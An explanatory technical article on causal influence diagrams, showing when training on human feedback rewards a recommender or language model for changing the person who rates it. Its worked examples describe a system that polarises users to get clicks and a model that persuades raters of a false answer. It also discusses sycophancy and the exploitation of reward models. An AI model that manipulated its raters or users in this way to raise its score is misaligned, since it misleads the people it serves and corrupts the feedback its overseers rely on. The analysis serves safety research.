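# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to influence human feedback

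## Causal influence diagrams and the vocabulary they need

Many AI systems learn from human feedback. A person reads an answer or scrolls through a feed, and training increases the score given by their ratings or clicks. But an answer can change what its reader believes, and a few weeks of posts can change what a user cares about. A system can therefore earn a higher score either by doing the task better, as judged by the person as they already were, or by changing the person so that the same output scores higher. The score alone does not distinguish between the two.

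How much current models influence people is an empirical question. For instance, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments that tracked changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Whether a training set-up rewards such changes is a separate question, and one can often make progress on it before running any experiment by asking what causes what.

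A causal influence diagram is a tool for doing so. It is a graph whose nodes stand for the system's decision, its objective and the relevant parts of the world, including the person, and whose arrows stand for cause and effect. The graph is "directed" because its links are arrows, and "acyclic" because following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021), the main technical source for the method, uses the example of a recommender system that picks posts for a user. Its designers reward clicks because they want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. Three variables are enough to state the problem: the post $D$, the user's opinion $O$ and the clicks $U$. The post affects the opinion, and both affect the clicks.

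### Variables, functions and noise

The arrows show which variables affect which. A structural causal model, a formalism due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, also specifies how. It has four parts, written $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables the modeller wants to reason about. $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of background or noise variables, one for each member of $V$, that stand for everything the model leaves out. $F$ contains one function per variable, which computes its value from its direct causes (its parents in the graph) and its own noise term. $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise. The noise terms must be independent of one another, so a factor that affects two variables needs its own node.

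Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all users are impressionable. Whether a user is impressionable is the noise term for $O$. Under the function for opinion, an impressionable user who sees a political post becomes heated, and everyone else stays calm. The function for clicks starts from 2, adds 1 if the post is political and adds 4 if the user is heated. Suppose for now that the system always shows a political post. Impressionable users then become heated and click 7 times, while the others stay calm and click 3 times, for an average of 5.

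All the randomness in the model comes from the noise. Given the noise values, the functions determine every other value in turn, following the arrows. The probability of any outcome is the total probability of the noise values that lead to it.

### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ in the model with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that $X$ equals $x$. In *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give the example that turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, but making the grass green tomorrow does not affect the sprinkler today. Green grass is still evidence that the sprinkler ran. The direction of influence cannot be determined from how often the two occur together, so predicting the effects of an intervention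 requires the causal graph as well as the statistics.

A potential response is the value a variable would take under an intervention. If $d$ is the apolitical post, $O_d$ is the opinion the user would have after $do(D = d)$, and $U_d$ is the number of clicks that would follow. The noise is the same in the actual and hypothetical worlds, so both concern the same user. In this model, a user who saw a political post and became heated must be impressionable, so an apolitical post would have left that same user calm and produced 2 clicks.

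$U_d$ mixes two changes, since swapping the post alters both the content on offer and the user's opinion. Separating them requires a nested counterfactual, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision while the actual decision stays the same. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks on the post the system actually shows, if the user held the opinion that the apolitical post would have produced. To define it for a user with noise $\varepsilon$, we first compute $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$, the user's opinion after the apolitical post. We then compute $U_o(\varepsilon)$, the same user's clicks when an intervention sets only the opinion to $o$.

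| User | Political post, $U$ | Apolitical post instead, $U_d$ | Political post, but opinion as after the apolitical one, $U_{O_d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Not impressionable | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Political posts bring in 3 more clicks on average than apolitical ones (5 vs. 2). Of these, 1 comes from the content itself (3 vs. 2) and 2 come from the content's effect on the user's opinion (5 vs. 3). The two parts sum to the total in this model, but they need not in general. Pearl calls the part that goes through the intermediate variable the natural indirect effect. The instrumental control incentive, which identifies when changing the human increases utility, is based on the same comparison between $U$ and $U_{O_d}$.

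In an online introduction to incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this by splitting the system's decision into two copies. The first affects the world only through the variable of interest, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the score, the system's influence on that variable matters to the score. In the table, the first copy is the post that shapes the opinion, and the second is the post that the user can click on.

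No single experiment on one user produces the last column directly, because the user would have to see one post and form the opinion that a different post would have given them. The number is calculated from the model's functions. It is also unclear what "setting" an opinion means. In the discussion under the lawn example, one commenter argues that talk of interventions presupposes a well-defined "set" operation for every variable. Such an operation is easy to define for a post but much harder to define for a person's opinion.

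### Decisions, utilities and policies

So far the post has had a fixed function, "always political". In the problem of interest, the system chooses the post, and the modeller wants to know which choice its objective favours. A causal influence diagram therefore has three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it maximises, and the rest are ordinary variables, also called "structure" or "chance" nodes. Authors usually draw decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds or octagons, and ordinary variables as circles or rounded boxes. In the recommender example, $D$ is the decision, $U$ the utility and $O$ an ordinary variable.

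Arrows into a decision, called information links, mark the variables the agent can observe when it decides. A variable without such an arrow counts as unobserved. In the full version of the recommender example, the user's original opinions have an arrow into a model of those opinions, and the model has an arrow into the choice of post. The recommender therefore sees the model but not the original opinions.

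A structural causal influence model adds functions and noise to such a diagram for every variable except the decision. The decision's function is the policy, usually written $\pi$, which maps what the agent observes to what it does and has its own noise term so that the agent can also randomise. Given a policy, every variable has a function, and the influence model $\mathcal{M}$ becomes an ordinary structural causal model $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, in which interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals work as above. Everitt, Carey and colleagues trace the idea of a structural causal influence model to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002 under another name.

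An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected total of the utility nodes, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$. In the example, the policy "always political" gives 5 expected clicks and the policy "always apolitical" gives 2. Randomising between the two posts gives a number in between, so "always political" is optimal.

### When one variable carries information about another

Influence travels only forward along arrows, so questions about influence depend on directed paths, which are chains of arrows that all point from cause to effect. Information can also travel against the arrows. Rain causes wet ground, for example, so wet ground is evidence of rain. Questions about information, such as which observations are worth having, need a different test called d-separation. It checks whether what is already known blocks each path between two variables, whichever way the arrows on the path point.

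*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the test partly through a fitness app that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the app cannot measure, so the app relies on a step count. It also has a rough estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone.

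Physical activity → step count → estimated distance is a *chain*. The estimated distance alone is evidence about activity. Once the step count is known, the estimate adds no further evidence about activity, so observing the middle variable blocks the chain.

Step count ← physical activity → fitness is a *fork*. The step count is evidence about fitness because both depend on activity. Observing the activity would block this path too.

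A *collider* is a node with two arrows pointing into it, and it behaves the opposite way. In a standard example of Pearl's, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm (burglar → alarm ← earthquake). Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, and the path between them starts out blocked. Hearing the alarm opens the path, because learning of an earthquake then helps explain the alarm and makes a burglary less likely. A call from the security company, which is an effect of the alarm, also opens the path.

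A set of observed variables $Z$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in $Z$, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its effects is in $Z$.

This test identifies observations that an optimal agent can ignore. An observation is "nonrequisite" if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect. The estimated walking distance is nonrequisite because every path from it to the other nodes passes through the step count. The step count is requisite because the fork through physical activity stays open.

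### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams were invented to help people make decisions, before they were used in AI safety. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf, which involved too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. Ronald Howard and James Matheson set out the general method in a 1981 technical report, which appeared in a journal only in 2005 (Horvitz, 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). From 2019, Everitt, Carey and colleagues took an objective as given and used the diagrams to predict what a system trained on it would do. This approach suits machine learning better than human institutions because, as the 2019 paper points out, an outsider may be unable to find out what a university is optimising, whereas developers know the objective function and inputs of the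 systems they train.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the early papers' terms "observation incentive" and "intervention incentive" became "value of information" and "value of control", and that "control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive". The method is still in use. *MONA* (2025) applies it to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with the paper's own training method, which is meant to reduce reward hacking over many steps, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to formalise its problem.

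### What a graph alone can support

Most results in this literature are about which incentives a diagram "admits". A diagram admits an incentive on a variable if at least one structural causal influence model that fits the diagram has that incentive. This is a weak claim because many models fit each diagram.

In the recommender, for example, the arrow from $O$ to $U$ means that the function for clicks may use the opinion, but need not. If the bonus for a heated user changes from 4 clicks to 0, the diagram stays the same, but $U$ and $U_{O_d}$ are now both 3 for every user, and the system gains nothing by changing opinions. Both models fit the diagram, so someone who has only the diagram cannot tell which one describes the real users.

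A rule for reading an incentive off a graph must therefore be proved both sound and complete. It is sound if, whenever it finds no incentive, no model that fits the graph has one. It is complete if, whenever it finds an incentive, at least one such model has it. D-separation is sound and complete in the same sense, because variables that it separates are independent in every model that fits the graph, and variables that it leaves connected are dependent in at least one.

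The models that prove completeness can be very artificial. For control incentives, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) builds one in which every variable is 0 or 1, one utility node always equals the decision, and all other utility nodes are always 0. This is enough to show that no sharper rule could work from the graph alone, but it is not evidence that real users respond to posts in a similar way.

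If the graph rules an incentive out, the incentive is absent for every choice of functions and probabilities. A designer can rely on that result without measuring anything, provided that the arrows are right and all of them are causal. If the graph admits an incentive, the designer knows where to look, but whether the incentive is present depends on numbers that the graph does not contain. The graph also does not show how large an incentive is, so the diagram and the verdict are the same whether a heated opinion brings 4 extra clicks or a hundredth of a click.

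## Instrumental control incentives: when changing the human pays

### Value of control

Decision analysts have long measured how much a variable matters by imagining that the decision-maker could set it. If the best attainable utility would rise, the variable has positive value of control. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Shachter's work of 1986 and define it for structural causal influence models. For a variable $X$ other than the decision, the test is whether the following gain is above zero:

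$$\max_{g^X,\,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}].$$

The second term is the most the agent can get by choosing only a policy. In the first term, the agent also chooses $g^X$, a new function for $X$ that may use the same inputs as the old one (the parents of $X$ and its noise term). Replacing a function this way is called a soft intervention. The ordinary intervention $do(X = x)$ is the special case where the new function is constant.

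The soft version matters when $X$ is something the agent observes. In the online introduction to incentives, Everitt and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. Fixing the forecast at "sunny" would make it useless. But if he could choose how the forecast depends on the weather, he would make it more accurate and water at better times. Control of the forecast therefore has value, even though the forecast affects the grass only through his decision. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues distinguishes such "incentives for information" from incentives for direct control, where the path from $X$ to utility does not pass through the decision.

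This test can pick out variables that the system has no way to influence, as the recommender example from the previous section shows. The best policy there is to show everyone political posts. The posts make impressionable users heated, and these users click 7 times each while everyone else clicks 3 times, for an average of 5. If the system could also set opinions directly, it would make every user heated and get an average of 7, so the value of control over opinion is 2 clicks. Now suppose that impressionability has its own node, with an arrow into opinion. Making every user impressionable would also raise the average to 7, so this node has the same value of control, even though no post can change how impressionable a user was on arrival.

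The graphical test also does not check whether the decision can affect $X$. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node after we delete the information links from nonrequisite observations, which an optimal agent can ignore. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always have a value of control incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

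For a system that learns from human feedback, almost everything about a person that affects their ratings would have value of control, including their mood before the conversation started and the beliefs they grew up with. Any system would score higher with raters who are easier to please, but that gives no reason to expect the system to change anyone.

### The definition

An agent has a reason to use its decision to control $X$ only if the decision affects $X$ and $X$ affects utility. The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, the total utility if $X$ alone responded to decision $d$, combines the two conditions. Carey and colleagues use it to define a control incentive, which later papers call an instrumental control incentive.

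A model has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ changes expected utility by way of $X$ in some decision context $c$ that can actually occur:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid c] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid c].$$

The decision context is the set of values the agent observes before it decides. The 2021 paper has the same inequality but does not state whether it must hold for some $d$ or for every $d$. It must mean some $d$, because if $d$ is the decision the agent makes anyway, then $X_d$ equals $X$ and the two sides are equal. At least one optimal policy is always deterministic, so a definition that required the inequality for every $d$ would never find an incentive.

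In the recommender, let $d$ be the apolitical post. The two sides are then 3 and 5, the average clicks from the previous section's table. These differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. For impressionability, both sides are 5 because the post does not change it, so there is no incentive.

As Carey and colleagues note, the difference between the two sides is the natural indirect effect of the decision through $X$:

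$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid c].$$

In the example, the natural indirect effect is 3 − 5 = −2 clicks. The effect is "natural" because each user gets the opinion they would have had after the other post, rather than one the modeller fixes for everyone. A model has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ when, under every optimal policy, switching to some other decision would have a nonzero natural indirect effect through $X$ in some context.

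### What the conditions include and leave out

The requirement that the inequality hold for *every* optimal policy matters when there are several. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that earns a reward of 1 whenever the user watches what it shows. The user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their preference. One optimal policy always matches the user's taste, and another always shows addictive content. Both earn 1 every time.

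We can apply the definition to this case by adding a node for craving, which addictive content switches on, and assuming that the user watches if the content matches their taste or if they have the craving. The score depends on the craving under the addictive policy, because without it the user would stop watching, but under the matching policy the user watches either way. Since the matching policy is optimal and does not rely on the craving, there is no instrumental control incentive on the craving. Yet training on this score could just as well produce the addictive policy. When there is no instrumental control incentive on $X$, the agent can act optimally without influencing $X$, but it may still influence it.

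This case also depends on the system identifying the user's taste without error. If it is wrong one time in ten, the matching policy earns 0.9 on average, while the addictive policy still earns 1. The addictive policy is then the only optimal one, and the incentive appears.

The definition also compares averages. Suppose that users give 5 clicks by default and a political post adds 1. The post also makes every user heated, which adds 4 clicks for half the users and removes 4 for the rest. If the system cannot tell the two groups apart, it shows everyone the political post and gets 6 clicks on average. It would also get 6 if everyone stayed calm, so there is no incentive on opinion, although each user's clicks depend on it. If the system can tell the groups apart, each group is a separate decision context, so the effects no longer cancel and the incentive is present. Information about individual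 people can therefore create an incentive to influence them.

Finally, the definition only requires the two sides to differ, so it can be met even when the influence hurts the agent. If political content added 5 clicks by itself but a heated user made 4 fewer clicks, the recommender would still show political posts, because they would average 5 clicks instead of 2. It would get 7 if it could show the same posts without upsetting anyone. The definition counts this as an incentive on opinion, because the utility depends on how the posts affect opinion, but the incentive is to avoid changing it.

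### The path criterion and its proof

In a diagram with a single decision, one can look for these incentives without knowing any of the functions. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, written $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. $X$ can be anywhere along the path, including its end. Unlike the test for value of control, this one does not require deleting any information links first, because the graph is acyclic and so a path that leaves $D$ never uses an arrow into $D$.

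The "only if" half is soundness, which means that without such a path, no model that fits the diagram has the incentive. The proof in the 2021 paper takes any model that fits the diagram and any policy, and goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, or none leads from $X$ to any utility node. If both existed, joining them would give the path that we assumed to be missing.

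2. Take the case with no path from $D$ to $X$, and fix the noise values $\varepsilon$. The functions compute $X$ from its parents, the parents from their own parents, and so on back to the noise. $D$ never enters this calculation, so changing $D$ cannot change the result, and $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for every $d$. Setting $X$ to $X_d(\varepsilon)$ therefore sets it to the value it already has, which changes nothing downstream. Hence $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.

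3. Take the case with no path from $X$ to any utility node. Now $X$ never enters the calculation of utility, so $\mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every value $x$. One of those values is $X_d(\varepsilon)$, so again $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$.

4. In both cases, the two utilities agree for every setting of the noise. Their averages therefore agree in every decision context, and the inequality in the definition never holds.

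The proof does not assume that the policy is optimal, so if the path is missing, the utility of a half-trained or badly trained system does not depend on its influence over $X$ either. The proof also does not assume that the noise terms are independent, so it still holds if two variables have a hidden common cause. An arrow wrongly left out of the diagram would break the proof.

The "if" half is completeness, meaning that when the path exists, at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive. The proof uses the copying construction from the previous section, in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so utility equals the decision. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under the decision 0, utility would be 0.

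Completeness does not establish that the incentive exists for real people, and neither does checking each arrow separately. A post might move a user's opinion from neutral to mild, while clicks rise only when opinions are extreme. Both arrows would represent real effects, but there would be no incentive to influence opinion, because the post never moves it far enough to affect clicks. One has to estimate the effect along the whole path, from post to opinion to clicks.

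The theorem also covers only one decision by one agent, so its conclusions may not hold for systems that adapt to each other. In an actor-critic set-up, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, which depends directly on the action, so no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the actor's utility. Everitt and colleagues observe in the online introduction that the actor nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control the state. This happens because the critic's objective is to predict the actual reward, so a good critic gives high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states.

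### The content recommender

Whether an instrumental control incentive is a problem depends on which variable it concerns. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the diagram admits an incentive on both. The incentive on attendance is unobjectionable. Illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect who gets ill, so there is no incentive on illness.

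The content recommender of Everitt and colleagues includes one such incentive that its designers want and one that they do not. Besides the user's original opinions, the system's model of them and the choice of posts, its diagram has nodes for the user's influenced opinions and the number of clicks. The posts and the original opinions together determine the influenced opinions. The number of clicks, which is the utility, depends on the posts and the influenced opinions.

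| Variable | Directed path to clicks? | Directed path from the posts? | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | No | Admitted | Ruled out |
| Model of the opinions | Yes, through the choice of posts | No | Admitted | Ruled out |
| Influenced opinions | Yes | Yes | Admitted | Admitted |
| Clicks | Clicks are the utility | Yes | Admitted | Admitted |

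Value of control does not distinguish between these variables. The system would gain from users who arrived with more predictable tastes, and from a better model of those tastes. But it chooses its posts after both are set, so it cannot use the posts to change either. Only influenced opinions and clicks meet the path criterion.

The system is meant to have an incentive to control clicks, but the designers were worried about its incentive to influence users' opinions. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the recommender may get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who made the same point in a 2019 discussion of filter bubbles. In his account, reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get more reward, and here the state of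 the world is the user's brain.

The path through opinion needs two arrows, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to clicks. Carey and colleagues see little hope of removing the first, since any post may change a reader's mind. They propose changing the objective instead, to reward the clicks predicted by a model of readers' original opinions.

The two "ruled out" verdicts depend on treating a whole series of posts as one decision. If the modeller instead draws a separate decision for each day, the opinions that Monday's posts leave behind become the original opinions on Tuesday, and if the system updates its model overnight, the model also depends on Monday's posts. Both then lie on paths from Monday's decision to Tuesday's clicks. The underlying system is the same in both diagrams, but "original opinions" means the user's opinions before the series in one and on a given morning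 in the other. As the online introduction notes, a diagram that treats a long series as one decision can't show which decision in the series an incentive belongs to.

### The two-answer example

The recommender's diagram has no numbers, and real ones would be hard to obtain. An invented case with only two possible outputs has the same incentive problem and can be solved by hand.

A language model can give one of two answers to a question, and a human rater scores the answer it gives. Answer A is accurate and leaves the rater neutral. Answer B persuades the rater of a false conclusion. A neutral rater would give A a fair score and see no value in B, but a rater persuaded by B would score it highly and consider A mistaken.

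| Answer | Score from a neutral rater | Score from a swayed rater | State the answer leaves the rater in | Real benefit to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accurate) | 1 | 0 | Neutral | 1 |
| B (persuasive) | 0 | 2 | Swayed | 0 |

In the diagram, the answer $D$ has an arrow to the rater's state $H$, and both have arrows to the score $U$. The real benefit has no arrow to the score, so it doesn't affect which answer is optimal. Only two of the four scores can occur, because A always leaves the rater neutral and B always sways them. The model therefore gets 1 for A and 2 for B. If it gives B with probability $p$, its expected score is $1 + p$, so the only optimal policy is to always give B. Training that moves the model from A to B doubles its score and reduces the benefit to the rater from 1 to 0.

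The test for an instrumental control incentive on the rater's state keeps answer B but gives the rater the state that A would have produced. In that neutral state, the rater gives B a score of 0 instead of the actual 2. Because the scores differ under the only optimal policy, the incentive is present. The natural indirect effect is 0 − 2 = −2, equal in size to B's entire score. The neutral rater's scores match the real benefit exactly, so in this example the score is wrong only because the answer changes the rater.

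The rater's state, however, has no positive value of control here. If the model could set that state directly, its best score would still be 2, which it already reaches by giving B. The older test can thus miss influence that an agent already has, as well as flag influence that it could never have. Such misses can occur in a particular model, but not in the criteria for diagrams. Any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable also admits positive value of control for it, because both criteria require a directed path from that variable to utility.

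We can also ask whether the model gives B *in order to* sway the rater. Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention that has the same path criterion as the instrumental control incentive. In the basic version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

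In the two-answer example, if A were guaranteed to sway the rater as well, the model would still prefer B, because a swayed rater marks A as mistaken and gives it 0. By this basic test, the model does not intend to sway the rater, although there is an instrumental control incentive on the rater's state. By a related test, which the online introduction attributes to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the model does intend to sway the rater. This test considers what the agent would do if its decision had no effect on the variable. If the rater stayed neutral whatever the model did, A would score 1 and B would score 0, so the model would switch to A. The results differ because B wins only if the rater is swayed, but swaying the rater doesn't benefit the model unless it chooses B.

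The example also shows that the size of the effect through the rater depends on the starting answer. Starting from A, changing only the answer or only the rater's state lowers the score from 1 to 0, but changing both raises it to 2. Starting from B, changing only the rater's state back to neutral lowers the score by 2. The instrumental control incentive is measured from B, because that is the answer an optimal policy gives. Removing the effect of persuasion from the score also requires choosing an answer to measure from, and the amount to remove depends on that choice.

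## The standard human-feedback training loop as a diagram

In the two-answer example, a rater reads an answer and the rater's score goes straight into training. Developers of language models usually put a second model between the rater and the training, which changes the arrows in the diagram. The incentive to influence the rater can then disappear even though training still favors the persuasive answer.

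### The steps of the loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic three-step pipeline. Developers start with a model that continues text and train it on example answers until it reliably answers questions. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this recipe, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and about 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

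The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x, y)$. Its training assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}},$$

and searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. If raters choose answer B over answer A in 73% of comparisons, the reward model learns to score B one point above A. Scores of 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do scores of 1 and 0.

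The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that drifts too far can score well with bad answers.

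The updated model can then write new answers for people to compare, which starts another round. Meta documented five rounds for its Llama 2 model, and according to Lambert the leading models of 2026 go through many. Modern pipelines also include rewards that involve no rater. If a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, no person's state lies between the answer and the reward, so that reward creates no incentive to influence anyone. The diagrams below cover the part of training that relies on human judgement.

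### Live feedback

With live feedback, a person's reaction to an output is the reward for that output. The diagram is the same as in the two-answer example, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the rater's state through the path answer → rater's state → score.

This path exists even if the system and the person interact only once. A person has to read an answer before judging it, and reading changes their beliefs, if only about the answer. A score that did not depend on the effects of reading would not reflect the person's judgement. The incentive may be stronger over a long series of interactions, but a single one is enough for the diagram to admit it. The theorem covers this case directly, since Everitt and colleagues' single-decision analysis includes contextual bandits, in which a system makes one choice in a given context and receives one reward.

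How the person gives feedback affects which kinds of influence increase the reward. Suppose an answer puts the rater in a good mood, and a cheerful rater adds a point to every answer's score. If the rater scores each answer separately, the good mood raises that answer's score by a point. If the rater compares two answers side by side, both get the extra point and the comparison comes out the same.

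Showing one rater both answers protects against B, though, only if the accurate answer, A, counteracts B's persuasion. If different raters each see one answer, B gets 2 and A gets 1, and the formula above gives a 73% probability that B is preferred. If one rater reads both and B still persuades them, B gets 2 but also lowers A's score to 0, and the probability rises to 88%. If reading A at the same time keeps the rater neutral, A wins by 1 to 0, and the probability falls to 27%.

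The diagram also depends on whose state the node represents. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth). If someone else judges, the diagram needs two human nodes. The person who wrote the prompt no longer affects the score, so the model has an incentive to influence only the judge. The drawback, according to Lambert, is that long conversations become impractical to label, because they have to continue in real time.

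The live diagram fits recommender systems that learn from clicks as they serve posts well, but it may not fit language models trained on user ratings. Lambert says preference data comes from a mix of paid work and consumer usage, with professional workforces producing the datasets for the most popular models. If a developer trains a reward model on a month of user ratings, the users replace paid raters, but their reactions to new answers do not affect the reward during policy training.

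### A frozen reward model

Suppose developers train a reward model on past labels and keep it fixed while they optimise the policy. The diagram then contains a chain that was complete before the current answer existed: past answers → past raters' state → labels → reward model. The reward model and the current answer both have arrows to the predicted score. The current answer also has an arrow to the state of whoever reads it now, but that state has no arrow to the predicted score.

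| Variable | Directed path from the current answer? | Directed path to the predicted score? | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past raters' state | No | Yes | Ruled out |
| Labels | No | Yes | Ruled out |
| Reward model | No | Yes | Ruled out |
| Current reader's state | Yes | No | Ruled out |
| Features of the answer, such as length or tone | Yes | Yes | Admitted |
| Predicted score | Yes | It is the score | Admitted |

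No person's state meets the criterion. This is one of the method's more reliable conclusions because the missing arrow reflects the design of the training process rather than an assumption about psychology. Developers know whether a reader's reaction enters the reward calculation.

The two-answer example gives the same result. Past raters scored A at 1 and B, which swayed them, at 2, and the reward model learned to predict these scores. With live feedback, returning the rater to a neutral state lowers B's score from 2 to 0. Here, returning the current reader to a neutral state leaves B's score at 2 because the reward model scores only the text, so the natural indirect effect through the reader is zero.

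B still scores higher, 2 to 1. The frozen reward model and the live rater give the same two scores, so the same answer is optimal, and anyone who reads it after training ends up just as misled. "No incentive" means only that the reward does not depend on what the answer does to the reader. The optimal answer can still influence the reader, because the reward model can contain a record of what worked on earlier readers.

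Everitt and colleagues say that if the content recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, the prediction must likewise exclude the effect of opinions that earlier posts have changed. They suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually, which would remove the effect of one post on another's clicks. This would not help in the two-answer example, because B sways the rater while the rater is reading it. The labels there would have to come from raters whom the answer cannot sway, or from an estimate of how such raters would have scored it, as in counterfactual reward learning. A reward model trained on those labels would score A at 1 and B at 0.

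The penalty for moving away from the starting model does not solve the problem either. The policy that maximises the regularised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives B 10% of the time and A otherwise, training raises the share of B to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. A stronger penalty makes the shift smaller, but B gains at every value of $\beta$ because its score is higher.

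With a frozen reward model, the policy can only learn forms of influence that the model already scores highly. Suppose a third answer, C, would persuade raters even more effectively than B and earn a 3 from them, but the reward model scores it at 0 because it resembles nothing in the labelled data. A policy that happened to try C would receive 3 points under live feedback and learn to repeat it, but would receive nothing from the frozen reward model.

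The drawback is that the policy can exploit mistakes that a live rater would correct. If the reward model gives 4 points to a garbled answer that every rater would score at 0, frozen feedback encourages an answer that live feedback would discourage. Lambert lists several biases in human comparisons that can pass into the final model, including preferences for certain openings, long answers, particular formatting and agreement with the rater's own views. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

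Some errors come from the reward model itself. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, explain that developers typically build one by adding a small layer to an instruction-trained language model to turn its internal representation of an answer into a score. The score can then depend on anything the representation encodes, including the answer's length and sycophantic phrasing. Their method splits the representation into a part that predicts human preferences and a part that does not, and bases the score only on the first.

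This kind of filter removes features that accompany human preferences without causing them. In the two-answer example, raters preferred B because it was persuasive, so even a perfect filter trained on their labels would keep persuasiveness. Removing it requires a judgement about which causes of a preference should count, which cannot be learned from the labels.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) gives a small graph in which the person is no longer on the path from the response to the estimated preference: response → surface features → estimated preference ← unobserved aspects of preference → true preference. The criterion admits an incentive to influence the surface features, because they lie on a directed path from the response to the estimate. It admits no incentive to influence the unobserved aspects of preference, because no directed path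 leads to them from the response.

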